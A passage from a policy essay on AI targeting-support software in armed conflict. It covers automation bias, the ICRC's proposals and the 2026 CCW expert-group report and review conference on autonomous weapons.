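All of them would keep a person responsible, and all have reason to want measured error rates and a log that investigators can follow. They disagree about whether the software may display the word "proportionate". The evidence on deference favours leaving it out, because people follow wrong advice even when they can check it, and no later event would reveal that this advice was wrong. Leaving the word out also loses little, since the officer can still see every number the software would have used to reach its verdict. Software that objects to specific breaches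 but never approves an attack could still provide much of the restraint on reckless commanders that Jensen might claim for a tested program.

### What the ICRC wants and what states have accepted

The ICRC holds that decision-support systems must enable combatants to make the judgements the law requires. Its *Frequently asked questions* (June 2026) warns that new military technologies, including AI, "often increase risks" instead of making battlefields safer for civilians.

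The ICRC wants binding rules on autonomous weapons. In an August 2026 working paper, it recommended banning those that target people directly and limiting the rest to "military objectives by nature" (ICRC, 2026). A tank is a military objective by nature, whereas a bridge becomes one only through its location, purpose or use. The limit would therefore keep autonomous weapons away from many of the classifications that depend most on context, but attacking a tank would still require a judgement about whether the harm would be excessive.

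States have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that decides by consensus. Its Group of Governmental Experts held 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The report sets out elements of a possible instrument but leaves open whether the instrument would be binding.

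The group's Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the elements at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' automatic, unofficial transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict. They also include measures to reduce risk during a system's life, based on a requirement that people can understand its use and expected effects.

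States interpret the words about human judgement differently. Russia said at the same meeting that each state should choose the form of control. According to another unofficial United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the words set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Under that reading, the report restates what IHL already requires, and the dispute over whether a commander must personally assess an attack remains unresolved.

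The report is weaker on several design questions. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and that the final version no longer referred to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. A state can still require all of these in its own contracts. Without traceability, it would struggle to compare predictions with results.

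The text mostly excludes ordinary decision support. It covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system", so a program that recommends targets to an officer does not qualify by itself. In Arab News' *‘A moral red line’?*, Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy called the agenda "very narrow" because it leaves out the growing use of AI to generate targets. In the same article, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations asked what supervision would ensure that operators use their own judgement rather than simply approve the machine's recommendations. A new United Nations forum on military uses of AI more generally, described in *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026), may take this up.

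The treaty's review conference considered the experts' report in November 2026 and, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Until at least 2028, the design of software that recommends targets to officers will depend mainly on existing IHL and on what each state demands of its own armed forces and suppliers.
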